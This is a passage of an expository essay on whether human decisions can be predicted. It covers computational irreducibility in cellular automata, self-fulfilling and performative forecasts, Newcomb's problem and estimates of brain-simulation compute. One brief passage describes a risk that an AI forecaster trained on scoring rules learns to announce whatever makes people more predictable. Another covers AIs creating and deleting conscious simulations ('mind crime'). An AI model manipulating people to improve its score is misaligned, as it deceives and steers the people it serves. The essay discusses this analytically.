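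Some cellular automata also have shortcuts. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes one for rule 102, which differs from rule 110 in a single entry: 011 leads to 0 instead of 1. Under rule 102, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if they are the same. After two steps, the neighbour's starting value has entered the calculation twice and cancels out, so the cell depends only on its own starting value and that of the cell two places to the right. After 4, 8, 16 and so on steps, it depends only on its own starting value and that of the cell the same number of places to the right. A predictor can therefore find a cell's value after 1,024 steps by comparing two cells in the starting row instead of making 524,800 updates.

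The two tables give no obvious sign that one rule has such a shortcut and the other apparently doesn't. Someone who didn't notice the cancellation might have called rule 102 irreducible too, so failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### A precise definition, and the systems that might fit it

Under the definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011), a process can be irreducible even if a program can predict it by passing through slightly different states and correcting the difference at the end. Requiring every predictor to pass through exactly the same states would be too strict. Let f(n) be the state of the system after n steps.

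- An *enumerating machine* is a program that works out f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). T(n) is the time that the most efficient such machine takes.
- An *approximation* of an enumerating machine produces a series of intermediate results in order, and a fixed program can convert the first into f(1), the second into f(2) and so on. Each conversion must take negligible time compared with T(n)/n, the average time per step.
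- The function f is *computationally irreducible* if every program that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can then compute f faster than the most efficient enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes f produces the intermediate results along the way. If it also converts each one as it goes, it becomes an enumerating machine, so it must take at least about T(n). The conversions add almost nothing to the running time, so the original program must also take at least about that long.

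The definition allows for a constant factor, so an irreducible process might still be predicted a hundred times faster than it runs. At that speed, the outcome of Maria's week of deliberation could be predicted in less than two hours. The definition also concerns programs that work for every n. For any single n, as Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest program just prints the answer. That program doesn't help a predictor who doesn't know the answer, but its existence means that only an endless series of states can be irreducible, not a single decision.

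Zwirn and Delahaye didn't prove that any particular system meets their definition. Their candidates include rules 30 and 110 and the powers of 2 written in base ten. The powers of 2 seem a poor candidate because repeated squaring can produce a large power without computing most of the smaller ones. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) makes much the same point about the powers of 3 and suggests other candidates, also without proof. Krumm and Müller consider it unclear how many functions meet the definition.

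Rule 30 shows how hard such proofs are. If it starts from a single 1, the column of values directly below that cell looks like a series of coin tosses. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reported that the column doesn't start repeating in its first billion steps. It offered one prize for a proof that the column never does, and another for settling whether finding the nth value takes at least about n steps of work. Both questions were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* by Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, a website about the problem.

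Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains that the starting row has to contain both the program and its input. Because rule 110 is universal, no algorithm can answer certain questions about it for every starting row. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) mentions one such question, which is whether a particular *glider*, a pattern that moves along the row at constant speed, will ever appear. But running the rule is enough to find out whether the glider will appear in the next million steps.

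Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later proved that predicting rule 110 is *P-complete*. This means that the problem is in P, the class of problems with reasonably fast algorithms, and that a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in P into it. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* describes the kind of shortcut that this makes unlikely, in which a predictor with enough processors working in parallel finds the state after t steps in a time that grows only like a power of log t. For a million steps, (log t)^2 is about 400. If rule 110 had such a shortcut, every problem in P would have one. Computer scientists generally believe that some problems in P don't, but they haven't proved it.

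*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and states that finding a cell's value under rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. The proofs don't establish this, because P-completeness doesn't rule out large savings in steps. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs a P-complete automaton that simulates another machine very slowly, for instance taking n^2 steps to carry out n steps of the machine's work. If the starting row encodes such a run, a predictor can run the machine directly and get the result of a million steps in a thousand.

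### Lloyd's deciders

The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, implies that some predictions must be slow, but it concerns all programs together rather than any one of them. It states that computers can solve strictly more problems if they have somewhat more time. For example, some problems take more than n^2 steps but no more than about n^2 (log n)^2. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) used the argument behind this theorem to show that decisions can be hard to predict.

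A *decider*, in Lloyd's sense, is a program that receives a problem and answers yes or no within a time limit. If it hasn't answered by then, that counts as a no. Imagine numbering all the deciders and all the problems and writing the answers in an endless table, which might begin like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
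| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **no** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | no | **yes** |
| Contrarian | no | yes | yes | no |

Suppose a predictor could work out any entry in the table within the time limit. A programmer could then use it to build a contrarian. Given problem 1, the contrarian runs the predictor to find decider 1's answer and gives the opposite. It does the same with decider 2 on problem 2, and so on along the diagonal. Since the contrarian also answers in time, it is itself a decider with its own row in the table, say row 5,000. But on problem 5,000 it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no such predictor can exist, and any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves.

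Elsewhere in the paper, Lloyd makes the stronger claim that predicting a person's decision takes at least as much effort as making it. His proof doesn't support this, and neither does a story in his appendix. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

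She had to predict only her husband, while the theorem concerns methods that work for every possible program, including one designed to defeat them. Many individual programs are easy to predict. If a program counts to a billion and then answers yes, anyone who reads its code can predict the answer without waiting for the count. Human brains are a small and fairly similar group among all the systems that can make decisions, and a method that predicts them well may fail on nearly all the others. Some people do the opposite of what they hear predicted, but Maria can't do that if nobody tells her the forecast.

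### Alice has a faster computer than Bob

Even a general predictor can succeed if it has more time than the programs it predicts. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines Alice trying to predict Bob. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has. For example, a single program can simulate any program that takes n^2 steps in about n^2.0001 steps. Aaronson therefore sets computational obstacles aside and asks whether Alice could physically obtain the information she needs about Bob.

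Suppose Maria tries to make herself unpredictable. She decides to accept the job if the 1,000th value in rule 30's middle column is a 1, and to work it out by hand. That takes about half a million updates, or nearly six days at one a second without sleep. Even if rule 30 has no shortcut, a laptop can make the same updates in a fraction of a second, so a predictor who knows her plan will have the answer before she finishes the first few rows.

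Aaronson's reply shows that prediction is possible in principle, but not that it takes little computation. Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and predicting a thousand people this way would take about a thousand times as much computation. To predict people with far less computation than a full simulation, she would have to leave out most of the detail.

### Leaving out the detail

*Coarse-graining* means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale quantities and dropping the rest. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this with all 256 elementary rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single value, which different blocks could share. They then looked for a new rule that correctly predicts how these values change.

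The test is whether two procedures always give the same result. One is to run the original rule for N steps and then replace the blocks by their values. The other is to replace the blocks first and then run the new rule for one step. If a is the starting row, f the original rule, g the new rule and P the replacement of blocks by values, the condition is

P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a))

for every possible starting row. It fails if two rows that look alike after the replacement can develop in ways that look different.

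Rule 146 passes this test even though the patterns it produces look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells, giving a block the value 1 if it was 111 and 0 otherwise. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Under rule 146, only 111, 100 and 001 produce a 1, so three 1s in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start.

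Rule 128 is very easy to predict, since every stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends until it disappears. But it leaves out most of what rule 146 does. If the starting row is random, the chance that a given block is 111 is only 1 in 512 after three steps and 1 in 32,768 after six. Rule 128 soon predicts little more than that almost no 111 blocks are left, although the cells are still changing in complicated ways.

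Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. One of these was rule 110, which they describe as the only elementary rule proven to be irreducible. They infer this from its universality, but the question remains open under Zwirn and Delahaye's stricter definition. The reduction of rule 110 to a simple rule was trivial. Rule 110 can never produce the five cells 01010, so that pattern can occur only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld gave the value 1 to 01010 blocks and 0 to all others, which made every value 0 after one step. The simple rule therefore predicts only that no block will be 01010 after the start. They also found a less trivial version with blocks of six cells, but it only reduced the 64 possible blocks to 63 values.

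Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining for the remaining 16 rules. Twelve of them, rules 30, 45 and 106 and their equivalents (such as mirror images), produce seemingly random patterns. The other four, rule 154 and its equivalents, have simple long-term behaviour, so the procedure can fail on a rule that isn't hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether more computing power would have led to a coarse-graining for these 16 rules too. In a 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argued that almost all cellular automata have one at a large enough scale.

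But Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted any grouping of blocks that met their condition, whereas a predictor usually has a particular question to answer. A coarse description of Maria might predict her sleep and spending very well but omit whatever will decide her reply to Bristol. On the other hand, the condition is much stricter than a forecaster needs, because the new rule must be right for every possible starting row. A useful forecast of people can be approximate and can fail in unusual cases.

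*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues more broadly that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. Its example is air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. The claim may be true of some questions about a system and false of others. We can predict the pressure without tracking individual molecules, but better variables wouldn't help us predict where one molecule will be in a minute, because that question is about the detail.

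### Whether people can be predicted roughly

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility, under any definition, rules out prediction only to the highest possible standard. If it means that no algorithm can answer certain questions about a system, it rules out only methods that must be right in every case. A definition based on running time guarantees a difference in speed only in the long run. In one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's examples, counting bacteria one by one is faster than an inefficient generation-by-generation program until about the tenth generation. If irreducibility instead means that exact prediction is NP-hard, there may still be fast approximate methods. No science predicts everything exactly and indefinitely far ahead, so falling short of that standard doesn't make something unpredictable in the ordinary sense.

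Tabatabaei Ghomi argues against philosophers such as Mark Bedau, who call a phenomenon *emergent* if nobody can derive it except by simulation. Bedau later specified that he meant accurate and complete derivation. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that by this standard every physical system is emergent, since nobody can predict any of them perfectly.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from Wolfram's claim that people are unpredictable, but it doesn't show that rough predictions of people are easy. No known shortcut predicts a distant value in rule 30's middle column with better than 50 per cent accuracy, so settling for 60 per cent instead of certainty doesn't help. Good ciphers are designed to have the same property, so that someone without the key can't guess even part of the message without a lot of computation. The theorems don't settle whether people are more like rule 30 or the air in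 a room, and *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) warns against assuming that results about automata apply to social behaviour.

Observations of people are more informative. Park and colleagues' participants repeated most of their survey answers two weeks later. Their detailed brain activity can't have been the same both times, so most of these answers must depend on something more stable. Short-term choices can be partly predictable too. Aaronson wrote a program that asked people to press G or H in any order they liked and tried to guess the next key. It only counted how often each key had followed the same few presses before, but it was right about 70 per cent of the time.

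Neither example involves a decision like Maria's, and a finely balanced decision may depend on details that a coarse description omits, such as a remark from her sister the evening before she replies. In that case, a predictor without those details can at best give a well-calibrated probability. Irreducibility would not prevent this, because a forecast of 70 per cent doesn't require tracing the thoughts that lead her to accept or refuse. But the exact wording of her email may depend on so many passing thoughts that only a full simulation could produce it, if anything could.

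## Predictions that reach the person predicted, and predictors that contain a copy

Even a forecaster with a full simulation of Maria can get her decision wrong by telling her the result. Suppose she has been offered a job and has resolved to do the opposite of whatever the forecaster tells her. She will decline if told she will accept, and accept if told she will decline. Knowing about her resolution doesn't help the forecaster, because either announcement would make itself false.

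A secret forecast can still be right. As Aaronson points out, the forecaster can put it in a sealed envelope for Maria to open afterwards, or give her an encrypted copy and hold back the key until she has decided. The British scientist Donald MacKay nevertheless thought that announced forecasts were important for free will. Even if physics fully determines what Maria's brain will do, he argued, she is not obliged to believe any forecast of her decision before she makes it, because believing it would change the brain state it was based on. Aaronson considers this less important because he thinks that if the sealed forecasts were always right, Maria's view of herself would probably change as much as if she had read them in advance.

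*Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) uses a similar argument to suggest that free will involves something outside physics. But a very short program can read a prediction and output the opposite without involving anything outside physics.

Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping a prediction secret isn't always enough. He imagined a person who wants above all to avoid being predicted and has the same information and computing ability as the predictor. This person can repeat the predictor's calculation, learn the prediction and do something else. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that the two calculations can't both finish in time. The predictor has to work through the person's calculation, which includes working through the predictor's. Each therefore needs more computing time than the other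 uses, and they can't both have that, though either could against a slower opponent.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Most people who hear a forecast don't simply do the opposite, and a forecast can be a number instead of a yes or no. In 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events* by Grunberg and Modigliani and a paper on election polls by Herbert Simon showed that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect in such cases. If p is the published forecast and R(p) is the outcome after people react to it, the forecast is correct when R(p) = p.

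If p is a percentage and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one correct forecast exists. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100, so the forecast and the outcome must be equal at some point from 0 to 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several quantities that affect one another, such as the prices of different goods.

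Suppose 56 per cent of voters would choose a certain candidate if nobody published a poll, but some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe. Her share of the vote falls by half a point for each point the published forecast p is above 50, so her share is R(p) = 56 − 0.5(p − 50). If a pollster publishes 56, she gets 53. If the pollster publishes 54, she gets 54, and the forecast is correct. If voters instead prefer to back a winner, and her share rises by half a point for each point above 50, the correct forecast is 62.

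The pollster has to know R to calculate these answers. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

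A pollster who doesn't know R could publish each result as the forecast for the next election. If voters keep reacting in the same way, a first forecast of 56 leads to results of 53, 54.5, 53.75 and so on, approaching 54. But if each forecast point above 50 lowers the candidate's result by 1.5 points, the correct forecast is 52.4. Starting from 56, the results are then 47, 60.5 and 40.25, and the forecast error grows each time.

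Machine-learning researchers call such feedback *performative prediction*, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. In credit scoring, for example, applicants change their behaviour to suit the model that scores them. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it has influenced would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining is certain to reach such a model if ρ, a measure of how strongly people react, is below 1. For the pollster, ρ is the number of points the result moves for each point the forecast moves, so it is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the last.

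Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that finding an approximately stable model becomes much harder when ρ is even slightly above 1. It is then, in general, as hard as finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists doubt that any algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. A pollster forecasting a single vote share can still find a stable forecast easily, by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The problem becomes hard when many forecasts affect one another.

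A forecaster can get round this by randomising. Suppose Maria accepts after any forecast of 50 per cent or less and declines after any higher one, so R jumps and no single forecast is correct. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50 and 50.1 per cent, Maria will accept half the time, and the forecasts will match the outcomes almost exactly on average. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a computer can efficiently find randomised forecasts of this kind however people react, as long as the forecasts influence only the outcomes and not the information they are based on. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) obtains a related guarantee without that restriction.

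But a reader can't learn from these forecasts what Maria will do. Separating the two figures shows that she accepted every time the forecast was 50 and never when it was 50.1. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass strict tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Rewarding accuracy can also encourage a forecaster to influence the outcome. Suppose higher forecasts encourage Maria, so that her chance of accepting rises evenly from 30 per cent if the forecast is 0 to 80 per cent if it is 100. A forecast of 60 per cent matches her resulting chance of accepting and has an expected Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Announcing 100 per cent scores 0.20, because it makes her more likely to accept and therefore easier to predict. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises this problem for AI systems that make forecasts. A system that learns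 to score well may learn to announce whatever makes people more predictable.

Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if people believed it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, so a forecast of heavy traffic may keep them away and turn out wrong. Savers in a bank run are trackers. They all withdraw their money if they expect everyone else to, and they all leave it in the bank if they expect nobody else to withdraw. A forecaster whom they trust completely could therefore bring about either outcome by predicting it.

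A forecast that comes true in a trial may still fail on a larger scale. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the forecaster's sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them.

### When each side models the other

In a negotiation, each side tries to predict the other and knows that the other is doing the same. The manager in Bristol will raise the offer only if he thinks Maria would otherwise refuse. Maria realises this, so she sounds reluctant. He suspects she is pretending, she expects him to suspect it, and so on without end.

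People usually reason only a few steps ahead about what others will do. In one game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to choose at random, with an average of 50, says 33. A player who expects the others to say 33 says 22, and the next step gives 15. Continuing forever leads to 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in the 1990s, many of the first-round choices were near 33 or 22 and very few were near 0. If the average is 36, the best choice is 24, and a player who reasons all the way to 0 loses. To win, a superintelligence would need to know how many steps the other players take, and reasoning many steps beyond them wouldn't help.

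In games of pure conflict, a weaker player can sometimes remove a stronger mind's advantage altogether by playing an equilibrium strategy. Suppose Maria hides a coin in one hand, and the manager wins £1 from her if he guesses which hand but loses £1 to her if he doesn't. If she chooses the hand at random, no predictor can win more than half the time on average, however much computing power it has. But people are bad at choosing at random. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson recalls that he couldn't beat his own key-guessing program even though he knew exactly how it worked. The program predicted one student correctly only half the time, and the student explained that he "just used his free will". A predictor who is right 70 per cent of the time would win an average of 40p a round from Maria, but she could reduce her average loss to zero by tossing another coin to choose the hand.

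Extra computing power helps more if the weaker side reaches its choice by calculation. The stronger side can then run the whole calculation, including the weaker side's rough model of its opponent, and choose the best reply. By Lewis and Richardson's argument, the weaker side can't do the same. But it may be able to make the prediction useless. If Maria has publicly promised to refuse any salary below £45,000 and can't go back on it, the manager can predict her perfectly and must still pay £45,000 or lose her.

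### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's problem* is about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. A Predictor shows you two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the second. The Predictor put the million in the second box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. It has played thousands of times and never been wrong. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who made the problem famous in 1969, observed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly between the two choices.

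The case for taking both boxes is that your choice can't change what is already in them, so both boxes always contain $1,000 more than the second alone. The case for taking only the second is that everyone who did so left with $1,000,000, while everyone who took both left with $1,000.

Aaronson takes one box because of how he thinks the Predictor must work. You could base your choice on anything, such as the number of letters in your first teacher's name. The Predictor can't know beforehand which fact about you will matter, so it has to know all of them. Aaronson therefore calls the problem *you-complete*, by analogy with NP-complete problems, which are the hardest problems in NP. He argues that a Predictor that can solve it reliably must be running a simulation so accurate that it amounts to another copy of you. While deciding, you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy. If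 you are the copy, taking both boxes will cause the Predictor to leave the second box empty.

Krumm and Müller propose a more general version of the idea. In their example, a machine scans a cook's flat overnight and simulates him on a computer inside a safe. It correctly predicts that he will make an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup, which he does on mornings when he remembers his late Canadian wife. They ask whether the computer must also have reproduced that memory, even if it ran much more slowly than the cook. They conjecture, but weren't able to prove, that a computer able to reproduce the output of every program must run most programs step by step. The conjecture concerns exact prediction. A neighbour who has noticed that the cook makes this omelette every year on his late wife's birthday can predict it without simulating him.

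A student made a similar objection to Aaronson, that a small amount of data would probably be enough to predict people very well most of the time, and Aaronson agreed that this was probably true. He had also told the class that the paradox remains if the Predictor is right only 90 per cent of the time. Few people choose by counting the letters in a teacher's name. Someone who knows that you have argued for years for taking one box might well reach 90 per cent without copying your brain.

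How accurate the Predictor must be for taking one box to be the better choice depends on how you reason. In causal reasoning, you count only what your choice brings about, so taking both boxes is better however accurate the Predictor is. In evidential reasoning, you treat your choice as evidence of what the Predictor expected. If the Predictor is right with probability a whichever choice you make, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × a on average, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − a) + $1,000. Taking one box is therefore worth more if a is above 0.5005.

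| Predictor's accuracy | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The threshold is so low because the possible $1,000,000 in the second box is a thousand times the $1,000 in the first. If the second box could hold only $2,000, the Predictor would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

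An overall accuracy of 90 per cent can be misleading, however. If nine people in ten take one box, a Predictor that always predicts one box is right 90 per cent of the time. But it puts the million in the box for everybody, so people who take both leave with $1,001,000. Evidential reasoning favours one box only if the Predictor's accuracy for people who take one box and its accuracy for people who take both add up to more than 100.1 per cent.

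Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem either. Aaronson supposes that you take only the second box with probability p and that the Predictor, knowing this, fills it with the same probability. Your average winnings are then $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 1.

Evidential reasoning therefore favors taking one box even if the Predictor is only slightly better than chance and contains no copy of you. But Aaronson's reason for taking one box, that you might be the simulation, doesn't apply if the Predictor worked only from a record of your past opinions, because then there is no simulation.

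### Models that might be people

If a predictor contains a copy of Maria, the copy may be able to suffer. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky worries that an AI trying to model people as accurately as possible would create people by accident. An accurate model of Maria has to predict what she says about her own feelings. If it does this by reproducing the processes that make her say it, the model may have feelings too, and it wouldn't have to be Maria to count as a person.

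The number of simulated people could be very large. Estimating Maria's chance of accepting to within about one percentage point took 2,500 sampled conversations. If each were a full simulation, it might contain a person who believed she was a pharmacist with a job offer, and who would cease to exist when the conversation ended. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that tests trillions of detailed hypotheses about people and deletes the wrong ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of harm *mind crime*. One of his examples is an AI that creates conscious simulations to study human psychology and destroys them when they are no longer informative.

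A learned predictor might avoid the problem by leaving out most of what happens in a brain. The friend's count of how often Maria orders fish is certainly not a person. Yudkowsky considers the more general reply that a model can be too abstract to be conscious and still give well-calibrated probabilities. He answers that this would be convenient, but that nobody knows whether it is true. His worry is hardest to dismiss for models that fall between a simple count and a simulation of Maria's neurons, and that can discuss her feelings at length.

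Aaronson suggests a moral rule against irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, which can be applied without knowing which programs are conscious. Under this rule, deleting the last copy of a simulated person would be like murder, but deleting one of several identical copies would be at worst like damaging property. The rule wouldn't fully settle the case of the 2,500 conversations, because each simulated Maria would have a few memories that no other copy had. It also doesn't address what she might suffer before she is deleted.

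Yudkowsky proposes that an AI apply a test, which he calls a *nonperson predicate*, to each model before running it. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It must never return the first answer for a model that is a person, but it may return the second for any number of harmless models. For example, a test could approve only the programs that use less than a kilobyte of memory. It would approve the fish count but be of little use to an AI that needs good predictions of people.

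No test can perfectly separate people from everything else. An entry on LessWrong derives this from the halting problem, the fact that no program can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. According to the entry, a practical version would probably be a series of tests, with simple ones to approve most models quickly and more complex ones for the rest. Butnaru, a commenter on the site, adds that the test must not do the harm it is meant to prevent, as it would if it ran a model to find out whether the model was a person.

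Yudkowsky admits that he has no such test apart from trivial ones. When a reader asked why a friendly AI couldn't work one out for itself, he replied that it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Until someone finds a better test, an AI that follows his proposal would have to reject any model of Maria that might be a person and use a cruder one, even if that made its forecasts less accurate.

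## What it would cost to simulate a human brain, and what a learned predictor costs

A cruder model of Maria might also take far less computation than a detailed one. How much less depends on what a full simulation of her brain would need, and published estimates for a human brain range from about 10^11 to 10^43 FLOP/s. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as adding two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a computer does each second. The H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10^15 FLOP/s.

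### Counting spikes

A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. The resulting pulse, or *spike*, travels along a fibre to the neuron's *synapses*, its junctions with other neurons, and raises or lowers the voltage of those neurons. The most common way to estimate the brain's computation is to multiply the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by the FLOP needed to model one spike arriving at one synapse.

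*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which means 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. The brain's energy use limits the average rate to far below the 100 or so spikes a second that many earlier estimates assumed. By one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. One addition (1 FLOP) is enough to model each arrival if all that matters is how far it moves the voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arrival in case other details matter, so the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

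This count applies if the computer does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Many simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. At one update per millisecond, they make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, nearly all at synapses where nothing is happening. The software's design can therefore change the total by a factor of 1,000 or more.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The simplest models need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, needs about a million. For 10^11 neurons, that is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's allowance for learning has the same upper end.

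Carlsmith considers dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a threshold-like function that takes 10 FLOP. The total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each do this for 100 inputs before the cell body combines their results, the total rises only to 1,120. But Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial neural network, which uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron to the millisecond. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence, partly because the researchers thought a smaller network might be enough.

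Counting parts can also greatly overestimate the computation needed. Carlsmith tries the method on the V100, a computer chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10^14 FLOP/s. The method may overestimate the brain's computation in a similar way. According to research he cites, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons mostly follows about ten variables. A model that tracked only those ten would be a coarse-graining, though, not a full simulation.

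### Estimates that don't count synapses

Another approach scales up from the retina, which researchers understand fairly well. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the work of 10^9 calculations a second. It has a million output fibres, and he allowed each of them ten detections of edges or motion per second, at 100 calculations per detection. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. However, the retina does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's spikes would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses, so the estimate for the whole brain depends as much on the choice of multiplier as on the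 starting figure.

Landauer found that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. (Anders Sandberg's published limit is about twice as high because he used a lower figure for the heat.) Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this kind of limit suggests, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive, partly because a digital computer might need many FLOP to imitate a physical process that erases nothing.

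The research group AI Impacts estimated how many signals pass between neurons each second and combined that estimate with the ratio of arithmetic to communication in a few existing computers. Nobody knows whether brains have a similar ratio.

| Method | Result for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Synapses × firing rate | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
| The same, with very detailed dendrites | 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
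| Scaling up from the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Energy | at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second |
| Communication between neurons | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

### Why the totals differ so much

The lowest published figure, 10^11, is in bits per second rather than FLOP/s. The mathematician John von Neumann calculated it in 1958 by multiplying 10^10 nerve cells by about 14 impressions a second. The highest, 10^43 FLOP/s, is for simulating the random behaviour of individual molecules, and comes from a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The same roadmap gives 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons. Most of the gap therefore comes from how much detail is simulated.

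Most attendees at a workshop on brain emulation expected the level of detail needed to lie between spiking neurons and the chemistry of metabolism, though they were not a random sample of neuroscientists. The roadmap estimated that simulating a brain would take 10^18 FLOP/s at the first level and 10^25 at the second. Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21.

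Carlsmith asked what it would take to match the abilities of a typical brain by any method, which is different from predicting Maria. A computer might write emails as well as Maria does without being able to predict what she will write. A full simulation has to reproduce what makes her brain different from other people's, so it may need more than 10^15 FLOP/s, and it's possible that no level of detail would be enough.

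### Worms, flies, mice and one human-sized model

By 2025, computing speed was no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed for two fairly simple kinds of model, one with point-like neurons and one that divides each neuron into five compartments. A single modern chip could run either kind of model for a worm or fly brain, and a mouse brain would take a small cluster. A human brain would take a very large cluster, but no larger than the biggest AI companies had built.

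Memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse and keep moving it around. El Capitan, a recent supercomputer, is about 42,000 times as fast as the Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that even the simplest human-scale model would need 20,000 graphics chips, which would spend most of their time moving data.

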